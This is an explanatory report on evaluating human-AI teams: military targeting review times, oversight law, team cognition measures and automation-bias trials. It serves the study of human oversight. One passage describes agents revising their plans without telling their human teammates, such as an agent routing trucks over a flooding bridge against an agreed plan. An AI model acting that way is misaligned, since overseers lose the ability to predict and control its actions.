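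The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and that its information systems are tools for analysts. It said the database in question only cross-references intelligence sources and is not a list of people the army may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the conditions of international law.

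If the officers' account is right, checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. At 30 minutes per name, an assumed figure that may still be too low, the list would take 18,500 hours, or a little over nine weeks for fifty analysts working 40 hours a week. These totals show only the scale of the work, because the list may well have included many people whom no officer ever reviewed for a strike. A large army could plausibly have found fifty analysts, so the volume alone would not explain such a short check.

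The check's criterion matters even more than its length. At a 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been on the list by mistake. Confirming that a target is male would catch the women among them and hardly anyone else. A civilian man with a militant's old phone would pass however long the officer listened to his voice. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the officers had causal power but little epistemic access.

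Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not released its records. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists disputed false-positive rates of 10 to 20 per cent as a finding about Lavender, which overstates their certainty. Much of the question could be answered from logs of when an analyst opened each file, which evidence they looked at, how long they took and how many targets they rejected. Any military that wants to show its checks are real should keep such logs from the first day.

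### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. A warning in the training slides might satisfy that wording, although knowing about a bias doesn't reliably prevent it. The Article sets no minimum rate for detecting errors and no other threshold for effective oversight.

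Hospitals and emergency services that use such systems have their own duties under Article 26. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. But the article sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained doctor with full authority and then send her 60 recommendations an hour. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule required healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by tools that support care decisions, but it also did not specify how long a clinician should have to review an output.

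The EU duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, which include dispatching emergency crews and triaging emergency patients. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

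The 2012 US directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The department updated it in January 2023 but left its core unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) at the time that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. Its central phrase still has no clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), so a commander could call 20 seconds appropriate without contradicting it.

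On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The deadline was 3 September, so an assessor should check whether a new text has replaced the 2023 one. CSIS wants the update to change the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The current definition covers a system that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and people usually apply it to the drone or missile. CSIS would extend it to software that chooses targets and directs the weapons. Even the wider definition would probably not cover software that only recommends targets, as long as a person approves each one, however quickly.

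Military practice may also be moving away from such approvals. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a future role for AI while the Pentagon was describing current practice. However, Bainbridge thought monitoring was the role people performed worst.

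The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more specific requirements in June 2026 in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, operators would need a way to intervene in or end an operation, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and enough data to monitor the system. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses. These provisions would make causal power and epistemic access easier to inspect, but the framework, as Liang describes it, sets no minimum time for a person to judge a target. Congress had still not agreed on the bill in mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

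## Measuring team cognition

A reviewer can stop a bad order only if they learn in time why it is bad, which usually depends on the rest of the team. *Team cognition* is how a team as a whole perceives, knows, decides and coordinates. Researchers have explained it in four main ways, and the choice between them determines whether an assessor measures what the members know or how they interact while they work.

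### Shared mental models

A *mental model* is the simplified picture of a system that a person uses to explain it and predict what it will do next. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird popularised the idea in the early 1980s. About ten years later, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse extended it to teams to study team training. On their account, shared mental models let each member foresee what the others will need. A shared model consists of *taskwork* knowledge, such as procedures and the limits of the equipment, and *teamwork* knowledge, such as who is responsible for what.

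The models do not have to be identical. A surgeon can work without the anaesthetist's knowledge of drugs, but needs to know that the patient's blood pressure may fall after a certain step.

A common way to compare mental models is to ask people how closely they think certain ideas are related. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, did this with drone crews. The steps are:

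1. Choose terms that matter to the task. The drone study used 11, including altitude, airspeed, shutter speed and fuel.
2. Ask each member, separately, to rate how related each pair of terms is. Eleven terms make 55 pairs.
3. Turn each person's ratings into a network, using a technique called Pathfinder that keeps only the most important links.
4. Count the links that two members share, as a proportion of all the links that either of them has. If Ana has 14 links and Ben has 12, and 8 are the same, their similarity is 8 ÷ 18, or 44 per cent.
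5. Compare each network with an expert one, because two people can agree and both be wrong.

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022) reviews this and other methods, including interviews, observation and eye tracking, and finds problems with all of them. Researchers can only measure what they think to ask about. Their questions can also change the answers, since asking how trustworthy an AI is may make people more suspicious of it.

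The method is harder to use when one team member is a machine. A language model can rate 55 pairs of words, but its ratings may have little to do with how it flies a drone. It is more useful to give the people 20 situations, ask them what the agent will do in each, and compare their answers with what it does. The assessor can also test the agent's information about the people by comparing its record of each person's role, location and workload with the facts.

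There is little evidence on shared mental models in human-AI teams. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in these teams usually describe weaker shared models than people in all-human teams. In one simulated emergency response, all-AI teams performed best and mixed teams performed worst. In another study, participants said in interviews that an AI member had made it harder to develop a common understanding, but the "AI" was a person, so their answers reflected their expectations more than its behaviour. Schmutz and colleagues found no study that had quantitatively linked shared mental models in human-AI teams to performance, so there is no basis for setting a pass mark of, say, 60 per cent similarity.

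### Team and shared situation awareness

Situation awareness concerns what is true right now, whereas mental models change slowly. Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, developed the best-known account of situation awareness from the late 1980s, largely through work on military aviation. She distinguishes *team situation awareness*, which requires every member to have the awareness their own job demands, from *shared situation awareness*, the degree to which members have the same awareness of what several of them need to know.

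According to the National Academies committee, Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That number counts only studies that found a link, so it does not show how often researchers looked for one and found none.

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures awareness by freezing a simulation:

1. List what each role needs to perceive, understand and foresee, by interviewing experienced people and studying their decisions.
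2. Turn the list into short questions whose answers the simulator records.
3. Start a realistic exercise, stop it at a moment nobody can predict, and blank the screens.
4. Have each member answer alone and from memory.
5. Score the answers against the simulator's record, then resume.
6. Repeat at other moments, both quiet and busy.

SAGAT only works in simulation because it requires pausing the task, which a hospital can't do on a real ward. Repeated pauses may also teach people which facts the assessor cares about.

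For conventional software, the assessor can read the agent's answers directly from its data. An agent built on a language model needs a stricter test, because it might look up the right answer when asked without having used that fact in its plan. The assessor should also change the fact and check whether the plan changes.

### A worked example

In the invented building search, suppose the assessor freezes the exercise while Ben is on the second floor and asks Ana, Ben and the planning agent the same ten questions.

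| Question | Who must act on the answer | Ana | Ben | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which room comes next?** | All three | Right | Right | Right |
| **Which floors has Ana closed?** | All three | Right | Right | Right |
| **How many people are still missing?** | All three | Right | Right | Right |
| **Where does the team meet after an alarm?** | All three | Right | Right | Right |
| **Is an aftershock warning in force?** | All three | Right | Right | Right |
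| **Which rooms has the team finished?** | Ana, agent | Right | Right | Right |
| **When will the stretcher crew arrive?** | Ana | Right | Right | Wrong |
| **How long will the drone's battery last?** | Agent | Wrong | Right | Right |
| **Is the stairway behind Ben blocked?** | Ben | Right | Wrong | Right |
| **Is there gas in the next room?** | Ben | Right | Wrong | Right |

The team gave 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87 per cent. All three members correctly answered the five questions that concern everybody, so the team's score for shared situation awareness was perfect, even though Ben was about to walk into gas and his way out was blocked.

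To find this problem, the assessor has to score each member only on the answers that member must act on. Ana and the agent each got seven out of seven, while Ben got five out of seven. Averaging these scores again would give 19 out of 21, or 90 per cent, and hide Ben's lower score. The assessor should therefore report the lowest individual score, and list separately any gap in a member's knowledge that could lead to a death.

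The table also helps find the cause. Ana and the agent both knew about the gas and the stairway, so the team needs a better rule for telling Ben, and another gas sensor would not help. A sensor might have helped if nobody had known about the gas.

Ten questions are too few to rank the members. If the questions were a random sample of everything Ben could have been asked, his eight correct answers would fit a true rate anywhere between about 44 and 97 per cent.

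### Transactive memory

*Transactive memory* is a team's knowledge of which member knows what. The social psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea in the 1980s, originally to describe couples. One partner remembers when the bills are due, the other remembers the birthdays, and each can ask the other. On this account, a team's specialised knowledge is spread among its members, who remember whom to ask for it.

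Researchers often measure transactive memory, a team's shared understanding of who knows what, with a 15-item questionnaire that Kyle Lewis published in 2003. It asks whether members have different expertise, whether they believe what the others tell them, and whether they work together smoothly. A more direct test can be done during a SAGAT freeze, when the simulation is paused for questions. The assessor asks each member which teammate would know, for example, whether the north bridge is open, and then checks whether that teammate does know.

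An agent can disrupt a team's directory of who knows what, because a language model answers every question in the same confident tone. People usually learn who the specialists are partly from hesitation and from remarks like "ask the pharmacist". Members of a disaster headquarters may never have met, so they may have no directory to begin with. An agent could help there by storing a list of who knows what, if somebody keeps it up to date.

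*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that team members should also know whom to rely on under which conditions. For example, an agent may be the best source on bed numbers at noon but a poor one at 3 a.m. if the night staff enter their data late. A questionnaire about expertise in general would not measure whether team members know this.

### Interactive team cognition

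In 2013, Nancy Cooke and colleagues proposed a different account, *interactive team cognition*, which holds that team cognition is the team's interaction itself. A team whose members have all the knowledge they need will probably still fail if they do not communicate it or coordinate. An assessor should therefore study how members communicate and coordinate, and does not need to decide whether a machine has a mental model.

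Cooke's group worked with three-person crews who flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. A good photograph needed three exchanges in order. The navigator gave the pilot *information* about the next target, the pilot and photographer *negotiated* height and speed, and the photographer gave *feedback* on whether the picture had worked. The timing of these exchanges produces a coordination score for each target:

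coordination score = (time of feedback − time of information) ÷ (time of feedback − time negotiation began)

If the information arrives at 10:00, negotiation begins at 10:02 and feedback follows at 10:05, the score is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. If the information arrives only at 10:04, the score falls to 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.3. A score below 1 means the pilot and photographer began negotiating before they had the target information.

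A higher coordination score isn't always better. In an experiment with 20 all-human crews, those who used text chat had lower coordination scores and more stable coordination patterns than those who spoke, but they did not perform significantly worse. Cooke and colleagues concluded only that the two groups coordinated differently. If a hospital compares a team that uses an agent by text with a team that talks at the bedside, it could easily mistake the effect of typing for an effect of the agent.

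Other measures need only the message log. Researchers count how often members volunteer information (*pushing*) and how often they have to ask for it (*pulling*). They can also record who sent a message in each minute and use software to look for repeated patterns. A team with very regular patterns is *rigid*, and one with hardly any is *unstable*. A *metastable* team has a recognisable routine but departs from it when the situation changes.

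### Planted disruptions

Assessors can also test how a team coordinates by giving it an unexpected event to deal with, which Cooke's group calls a "roadblock". The assessor introduces a change that one member can see but another must act on, such as a new target that only the navigator hears about. The assessor then uses the log to check who noticed, whom they told, what the team did and how long it took. The team passes if the necessary members noticed and acted in time, even if the others did not know about the change.

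On a simulated ward, the assessor could stop new laboratory results from reaching the agent. The team passes if the nurse notices that the agent's advice is based on old results and tells the doctor, and they then treat the patient correctly. Nobody could pass this test alone if only the nurse can see the results and only the doctor can change the prescription.

The disruption has to be noticeable. In one experiment, Cooke and colleagues cut communication between crew members, but the crews mostly did not notice because people using text chat do not expect an immediate reply. Slow teams can also finish before they reach some disruptions, so the assessor should report how many each team met as well as how many it overcame.

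An agent can itself disrupt a team. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues analysed two experiments in which crews faced faults in their automation and in an agent secretly played by a person. In one of the group's experiments, crews overcame more of the automation faults as they gained practice, but fewer of the agent faults. Experience with an agent therefore does not necessarily help people recover when it starts to behave strangely.

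### Knowledge or interaction

A second experiment, with 20 human crews, offers some support for interactive team cognition. Observers' average rating of the crews' teamwork rose from 1.74 out of five in the first mission to 3.37 in the fourth, but the similarity of the members' mental models did not change significantly between the first and last missions. The crews apparently learned to work together without coming to think more alike. This is only modest evidence, because a study of 20 teams can miss a real change and the researchers had to drop some of the ratings after listing one term twice and leaving out another.

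Supporters of the knowledge-based accounts can answer that many studies of human teams have linked shared knowledge to performance. Message logs are also hard to interpret without knowing what the members know. A crew may send few messages because its members anticipate one another's needs or because nobody has noticed the problem. In the same experiment, crews that sent more messages tended to perform slightly worse, but with so few teams the correlation of −0.34 could easily be due to chance.

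Whether team cognition is knowledge or interaction is partly a matter of definition, but in practice the methods complement each other. In the building search, SAGAT would show that Ben does not know about the gas. A planted disruption would show whether Ana or the agent warns him before he opens the door. If one of them always does, his ignorance at the freeze matters much less. An assessor who can use only one method should probably choose disruptions, because they come closer to the outcome that matters, and ask questions afterwards to find out why a team failed.

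### The synthetic pilot

The best-documented use of these measures is the research by Cooke's group in Arizona on the synthetic crew member mentioned earlier. The main experiment compared 30 crews, ten of each type, with three different pilots:

- a *cognitive model*, which is a program that imitates human memory, language and decision-making;
- a novice, recruited in the same way as the rest of the crew;
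- a *trained confederate*, a member of the research team who followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right time.

The other two crew members were always recruited participants, mostly students. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes and communicated only by text. Crews started every mission with 1,000 points and lost points for alarms, warnings, and missed or slow photographs. The table combines the results from Cooke and colleagues with those from *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (Demir and colleagues, 2019), which analysed the crews' stability.

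| | Cognitive model | Novice | Trained confederate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team score** | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| **Pilot's own score** | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| **Efficiency at each target** | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| **Observers' rating of teamwork, 1 to 5** | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| **Average number of status updates** | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| **Questions about others' status, first and last mission** | 5.5, then 5.8 | 14.2, then 7.4 | 17.9, then 12.7 |
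| **Average number of repeated requests** | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| **Pattern of coordination** | Rigid | Unstable | Metastable |

The crews with the cognitive model and the crews with novices did not differ significantly in team score. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the study, therefore reported that the synthetic crews performed as well as all-human ones over a whole mission but processed targets less efficiently.

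That conclusion is somewhat generous to the cognitive model. In four of its 50 missions, technical problems stopped it from interacting with its crew, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. This makes sense for studying teamwork, but a commander would count the failures when judging the system. The synthetic crews' scores also fell between the first and last missions, while the novices' scores did not change significantly and the confederate's crews improved over the first four missions.

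In an earlier test of 120 runs with simple simulated partners, the cognitive model scored 889, compared with about 765 for the novice pilots in the experiment. With real people, it averaged 608. The technical failures may explain some of the drop, but an agent that outscores people when tested with simulated partners can still do worse than them on a real team.

The crews' messages suggest why. Members of the synthetic crews volunteered fewer updates, repeated more requests and did not ask fewer questions as they gained experience. Cooke and colleagues say these crews pulled (requested) more information than they pushed (volunteered). That description fits the counts in the table poorly, because the synthetic crews also asked fewer questions than the others. According to Schmutz and colleagues, a related paper on the same task found that synthetic crews both pushed and pulled less information.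 A safer reading is that the synthetic crews exchanged less information overall and did not learn to anticipate each other's needs.

Some of this may have come from the cognitive model's restricted English. The researchers gave participants a template for writing to it, and people may volunteer less when every remark has to fit one. Current language models understand ordinary English far better. But Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models checked for mutual understanding less often than people did and tended to assume it. Better understanding of English therefore may not have solved the problem of anticipation.

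The label "synthetic" probably does not explain the missing updates. In the second 20-crew experiment, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half the crews that theirs was a machine. Those crews did not send significantly fewer updates than the others. They gave the pilot more suggestions (696, compared with 511), liked the pilot more and performed about equally well. Most of them later said they had suspected the pilot was human, although the wording of the question may have prompted that answer.

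The crews differed most in how often they overcame the planted disruptions. The odds of overcoming one were about four times as high with the trained confederate as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the cognitive model. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, reports that human-autonomy teams score significantly lower than human teams on coordinated awareness. In this experiment, crews with the cognitive model did significantly worse than crews with the trained confederate, but not significantly worse than crews with a novice.

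Demir and colleagues found that the metastable crews performed best, and that crews with too much or too little stability performed worse. Metastability is a plausible explanation, but the confederate was also a better pilot and had a script for good communication, so metastability may have been a sign of that skill rather than the reason for the crews' success. The synthetic crews' regular patterns also came partly from periods when nobody sent a message, and silence is weak evidence of a strict routine.

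### AI advisors as coaches

Cooke and colleagues saw the confederate's results as evidence that an expert agent could train a crew by example. The expert in their experiment was a person, however, so the results show what such an agent might achieve if someone could build it.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, pursued a more direct form of coaching in its Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme. AI advisors watched small teams carry out search-and-rescue missions in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, tried to infer from the players' actions what they knew and intended, and then gave advice. An advisor like this has to measure team cognition continuously, without stopping to ask questions.

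An evaluation should test the inference and the advice separately. To test the inference, the assessor can freeze the game, ask a player which rooms they think are still unsearched, and compare the answer with the advisor's inference. To test the advice, the assessor should compare advised teams with teams that have no advisor and teams that receive general reminders equally often, because any reminder to share information, even one from a timer, might help a new team. The assessor should also count how often advice interrupted somebody or sent them the wrong way.

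### When the agent's behaviour changes

All these measures assess team cognition at one moment or during one exercise. Lou and colleagues question how long the results remain useful when a team includes agents that revise their own plans. The theory of team situation awareness assumes that members correct differences in their understanding by continually updating one another. Lou and colleagues argue that updating can instead widen these differences, and that people can share an agent's awareness of the situation while losing control over what it does. Their argument is theoretical but plausible.

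Suppose an officer and an agent agree at 2 a.m. that the north bridge will flood by six and that the supply trucks should go south. At three, the agent learns that fuel is short and plans a quick trip over the north bridge before the water rises. If an assessor asks them about the water level, both answer correctly. The assessor can reveal the disagreement only by asking the officer what the agent will do in the next half hour and comparing the answer with the agent's plan and actions. Repeating the question during the night shows how long a shared understanding lasts.

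Lindley and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, describe a related problem with written records. A plan can remain in a shared folder after people have stopped following it, and an agent that reads the folder may still act on it. They use the term "coordination continuity" for a team's ability to maintain a workable basis for action as the work changes. They developed the idea from two research teams and their own work with agents, none of which involved emergencies, and have not yet tested it. A headquarters could run a simple test in an exercise by leaving a cancelled plan in the folder and recording which people and agents act on it.

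Good results in such tests show only that these people, with this version of the agent, coped with these situations. They do not show that the agent understands its teammates, since it may have passed by following a pattern that fails elsewhere. They also give little evidence of how the team would cope with an adversary who has studied the agent, or how an untested night shift would perform.

The assessor should therefore record the agent's model version, instructions, memory settings and access to tools with every score. If any of these change, the team should not rely on the old results until it has repeated the disruptions that could lead to a death and the questions about what the agent will do next.

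## Measuring trust and correcting it

A team may understand the situation well and still follow its agent when the agent is wrong (*over-reliance*) or reject it when it is right (*under-reliance*). To correct either mistake, an assessor has to distinguish three things that people tend to call trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. *Reliance* is whether the person then follows the agent. *Trustworthiness* is how well the agent performs.

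People do not always rely on an agent as much as they trust it. A nurse may trust a sepsis agent but be too busy to open it, while a tired colleague may follow an agent she distrusts because checking would take too long. Relying too much or too little on automation is harmful. When the automated navigation failed on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

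### When trust fits the agent

*Trust calibration* is the match between how much people trust an agent and how reliable it is in a given situation. Lee and See add two further properties, *resolution* and *specificity*, because trust can be right on average and still be wrong in each situation.

Suppose the drone in the building search correctly assesses 90 per cent of clear rooms and 60 per cent of smoky ones, and Ben encounters both equally often. If he expects it to be right 75 per cent of the time in every room, his expectation matches its overall accuracy, but he trusts it too much in smoke and too little in clear air. His trust has poor resolution, meaning that it hardly changes when the agent's ability changes a lot.

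Specificity comes in two forms. *Functional specificity* means that Ben can trust the drone to find its way without trusting it to recognise a body under rubble. *Temporal specificity* means that his trust drops when smoke fills the corridor and recovers when the air clears.

People base their trust on three kinds of information:

- *performance*, or what the agent has done so far;
- *process*, or how it works;
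- *purpose*, or why its designers built it.

A nurse might trust a sepsis agent because it caught last month's cases, because she knows which test results it uses, or because it was designed for wards like hers. Trust that rests on only one of these reasons is fragile. All three are weaker for agents built on language models, because an update can make last month's record irrelevant, few users can inspect how the model works, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A hospital can at least give staff the agent's error rates on the hospital's own patients and a list of tasks the agent is not meant to do.

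Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment which suggests that picking suspicious people as reviewers may not help. In one condition, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. One possible explanation is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust, though Lee and See say this needs more research.

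### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from one to seven. The five statements about distrust come before the seven about trust, and Gutzwiller and colleagues argued in 2019 that this fixed order may bias the answers in the system's favour. Researchers can easily guard against this by shuffling the statements.

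The larger problem, which shuffling doesn't solve, is that an average of 5.5 may be too low for one agent and far too high for another. A change in the score is also easy to misread. Schmutz and colleagues report that trust in AI teammates tends to start too high and then decline, whereas trust in all-human teams usually grows. A falling score may therefore mean that people are learning what the agent can't do. Most of these studies also asked one person about one AI, so they provide little evidence about teams in which, for example, the doctor trusts the agent but the nurse doesn't.

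### First answer, advice, final answer

Behaviour is a better guide. The assessor records a person's first answer, shows them the agent's advice, and then records their final answer. Two rates follow from this:

right switches = wrong first answers changed to the agent's correct one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the agent right

right refusals = correct first answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the agent wrong

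In the invented example below, two nurses, Dina and Karl, each decide which of the same 100 patients need an urgent review. Before seeing the agent's advice, each nurse is correct for 70 patients. The agent is correct for 80.

| First answer | Agent's advice | Cases | Dina's final answer | Karl's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Right | 60 | Keeps all 60 | Keeps all 60 |
| **Wrong** | Right | 20 | Switches in 15 | Switches in 9 |
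| **Right** | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her own in 9 | Keeps his own in 3 |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 | Keeps all 10 |
| **Final answers that agree with the agent** | | 100 | 86 | 86 |
| **Final answers that are right** | | 100 | 84 | 72 |

Dina switched to the advice in 15 of the 20 cases where she should have (75 per cent) and refused it in nine of the ten where she should have (90 per cent), while Karl's rates were 45 and 30 per cent. A manager who looked only at agreement would miss this difference, mainly because in 70 of the 86 cases where each nurse agreed with the advice, the nurse had already reached the same answer before seeing it.

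Karl's average also hides harm. The agent corrected nine of his mistakes but talked him out of seven correct answers, so his correct answers rose only from 70 to 72. If those seven answers were for the urgent patients, the ward would have been safer without the agent.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two rates for 46 physicians. Each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw a language-model system's answer with its cited sources, and could then revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They switched to the system's answer in 64.3 per cent of cases where only the system was right, and kept their own in 64.6 per cent of cases where only they were right.

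When physicians thought that at least one cited source supported the system's answer, they adopted correct advice in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent when they saw no support. But they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when it seemed supported, compared with 23 of 25 when it did not. Wrong advice can seem supported because a source can be about the right disease without showing that the answer is correct. These numbers are small, and the good and bad citations were not assigned at random, so physicians may have judged a source supportive partly because they already found the answer convincing.

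The method may understate how much people rely on the agent in ordinary work, because asking them for a first answer makes them think. Some of the improvement may also come from looking at the question a second time, which researchers can check with a comparison group that reconsiders without advice. Cases in which the person is right and the agent is wrong are also rare, so researchers plant errors. If an agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the person is right in 70 per cent of those cases, an assessor would need about 1,400 cases to collect 50 in which only the person is right.

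Evaluators who plant errors to test people's trust in an aid should include both wrong recommendations and problems the aid fails to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of *commission*, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of *omission*, when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. A test that contains only wrong recommendations will not detect omissions.

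### The trial with planted errors

One possible safeguard is training doctors to question an agent. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

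Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received then graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

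| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| **Score for the top-choice diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The scores are averages across all six cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the physicians lost about 28 points of reasoning score in each of those cases. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

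The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not fully protect doctors from being misled by AI errors. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without AI. Physicians who ignored a planted error still lacked the correct advice that the other group received, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect that lack rather than the effect of wrong advice. The agent was wrong in half its cases, which makes it much worse than one a hospital would knowingly buy, and the patients were fictitious. The sample was also small, and the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results cover.

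### Other evidence from clinics, emergencies and defence

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated experiment with 223 health professionals that, unlike the previous trial, also measured diagnostic accuracy without AI advice. Incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy below that baseline.

Experience reduces over-reliance on AI but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

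Some of this may have little to do with AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label. Telling staff to distrust AI would therefore miss part of the problem, because people find it hard to set aside a wrong suggestion from anyone.

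*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports the most reassuring result, from a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in a real clinic. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the doctors had used PreA's assessment, and did little better than chance, so the doctors were evidently not copying it wholesale. But the analysis did not test what doctors would do with a wrong assessment, and a doctor can adopt a wrong idea and still write it up in the usual way.

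Evidence on soldiers and emergency crews is thinner. Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the study is mainly a reason to watch for over-reliance in recruits who have just finished a short AI course. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a guide robot during a staged fire alarm, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

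### Remedies and what they cost

**Showing confidence.** Showing how confident a system is can help if the numbers are accurate, meaning that about 90 of every 100 answers marked "90 per cent" are right. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment described earlier, showing uncertainty mainly helped people reject bad plans. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger version with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

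The trial is the best evidence so far for a remedy in this setting, though it can't show which part of the display worked. The three models in effect provided a second opinion, and they may detect planted errors more easily than natural errors that all the models share. The hospital also has to run and maintain three more models. A green light on a wrong answer could mislead doctors as badly as an irrelevant citation.

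A system can ask for the person's judgement before showing its advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this design in 2021, along with two others that made people wait for the advice or request it. In their study of 199 participants, people followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they simply received the advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. Asking first also takes extra time, and someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice, so the assessor should check both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors did better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they saw it before or after forming their own. A hospital can't determine from that average improvement which order protects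 patients from wrong advice.

A forced pause of 20 seconds on each of the 40 crew movements an hour in the flood headquarters would take up more than 13 minutes of the coordinator's hour. Reserving the pause for orders that nobody can reverse, and giving the person something to do during it, is more sensible. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing an explicit check before anyone revises an answer. In air defence, there may be no time for a pause or a check.

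**Letting users see the agent fail in training.** In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant. Those who had experienced its failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not always thoroughly enough. Half the people who followed Robinette's robot had seen it fail, so a single bad demonstration may have little effect on whether people follow an agent once an alarm sounds. Trainees should see the agent both fail and succeed, in realistic proportions, or they may reject it altogether. This training takes time, and a hospital has to repeat it when the agent changes.

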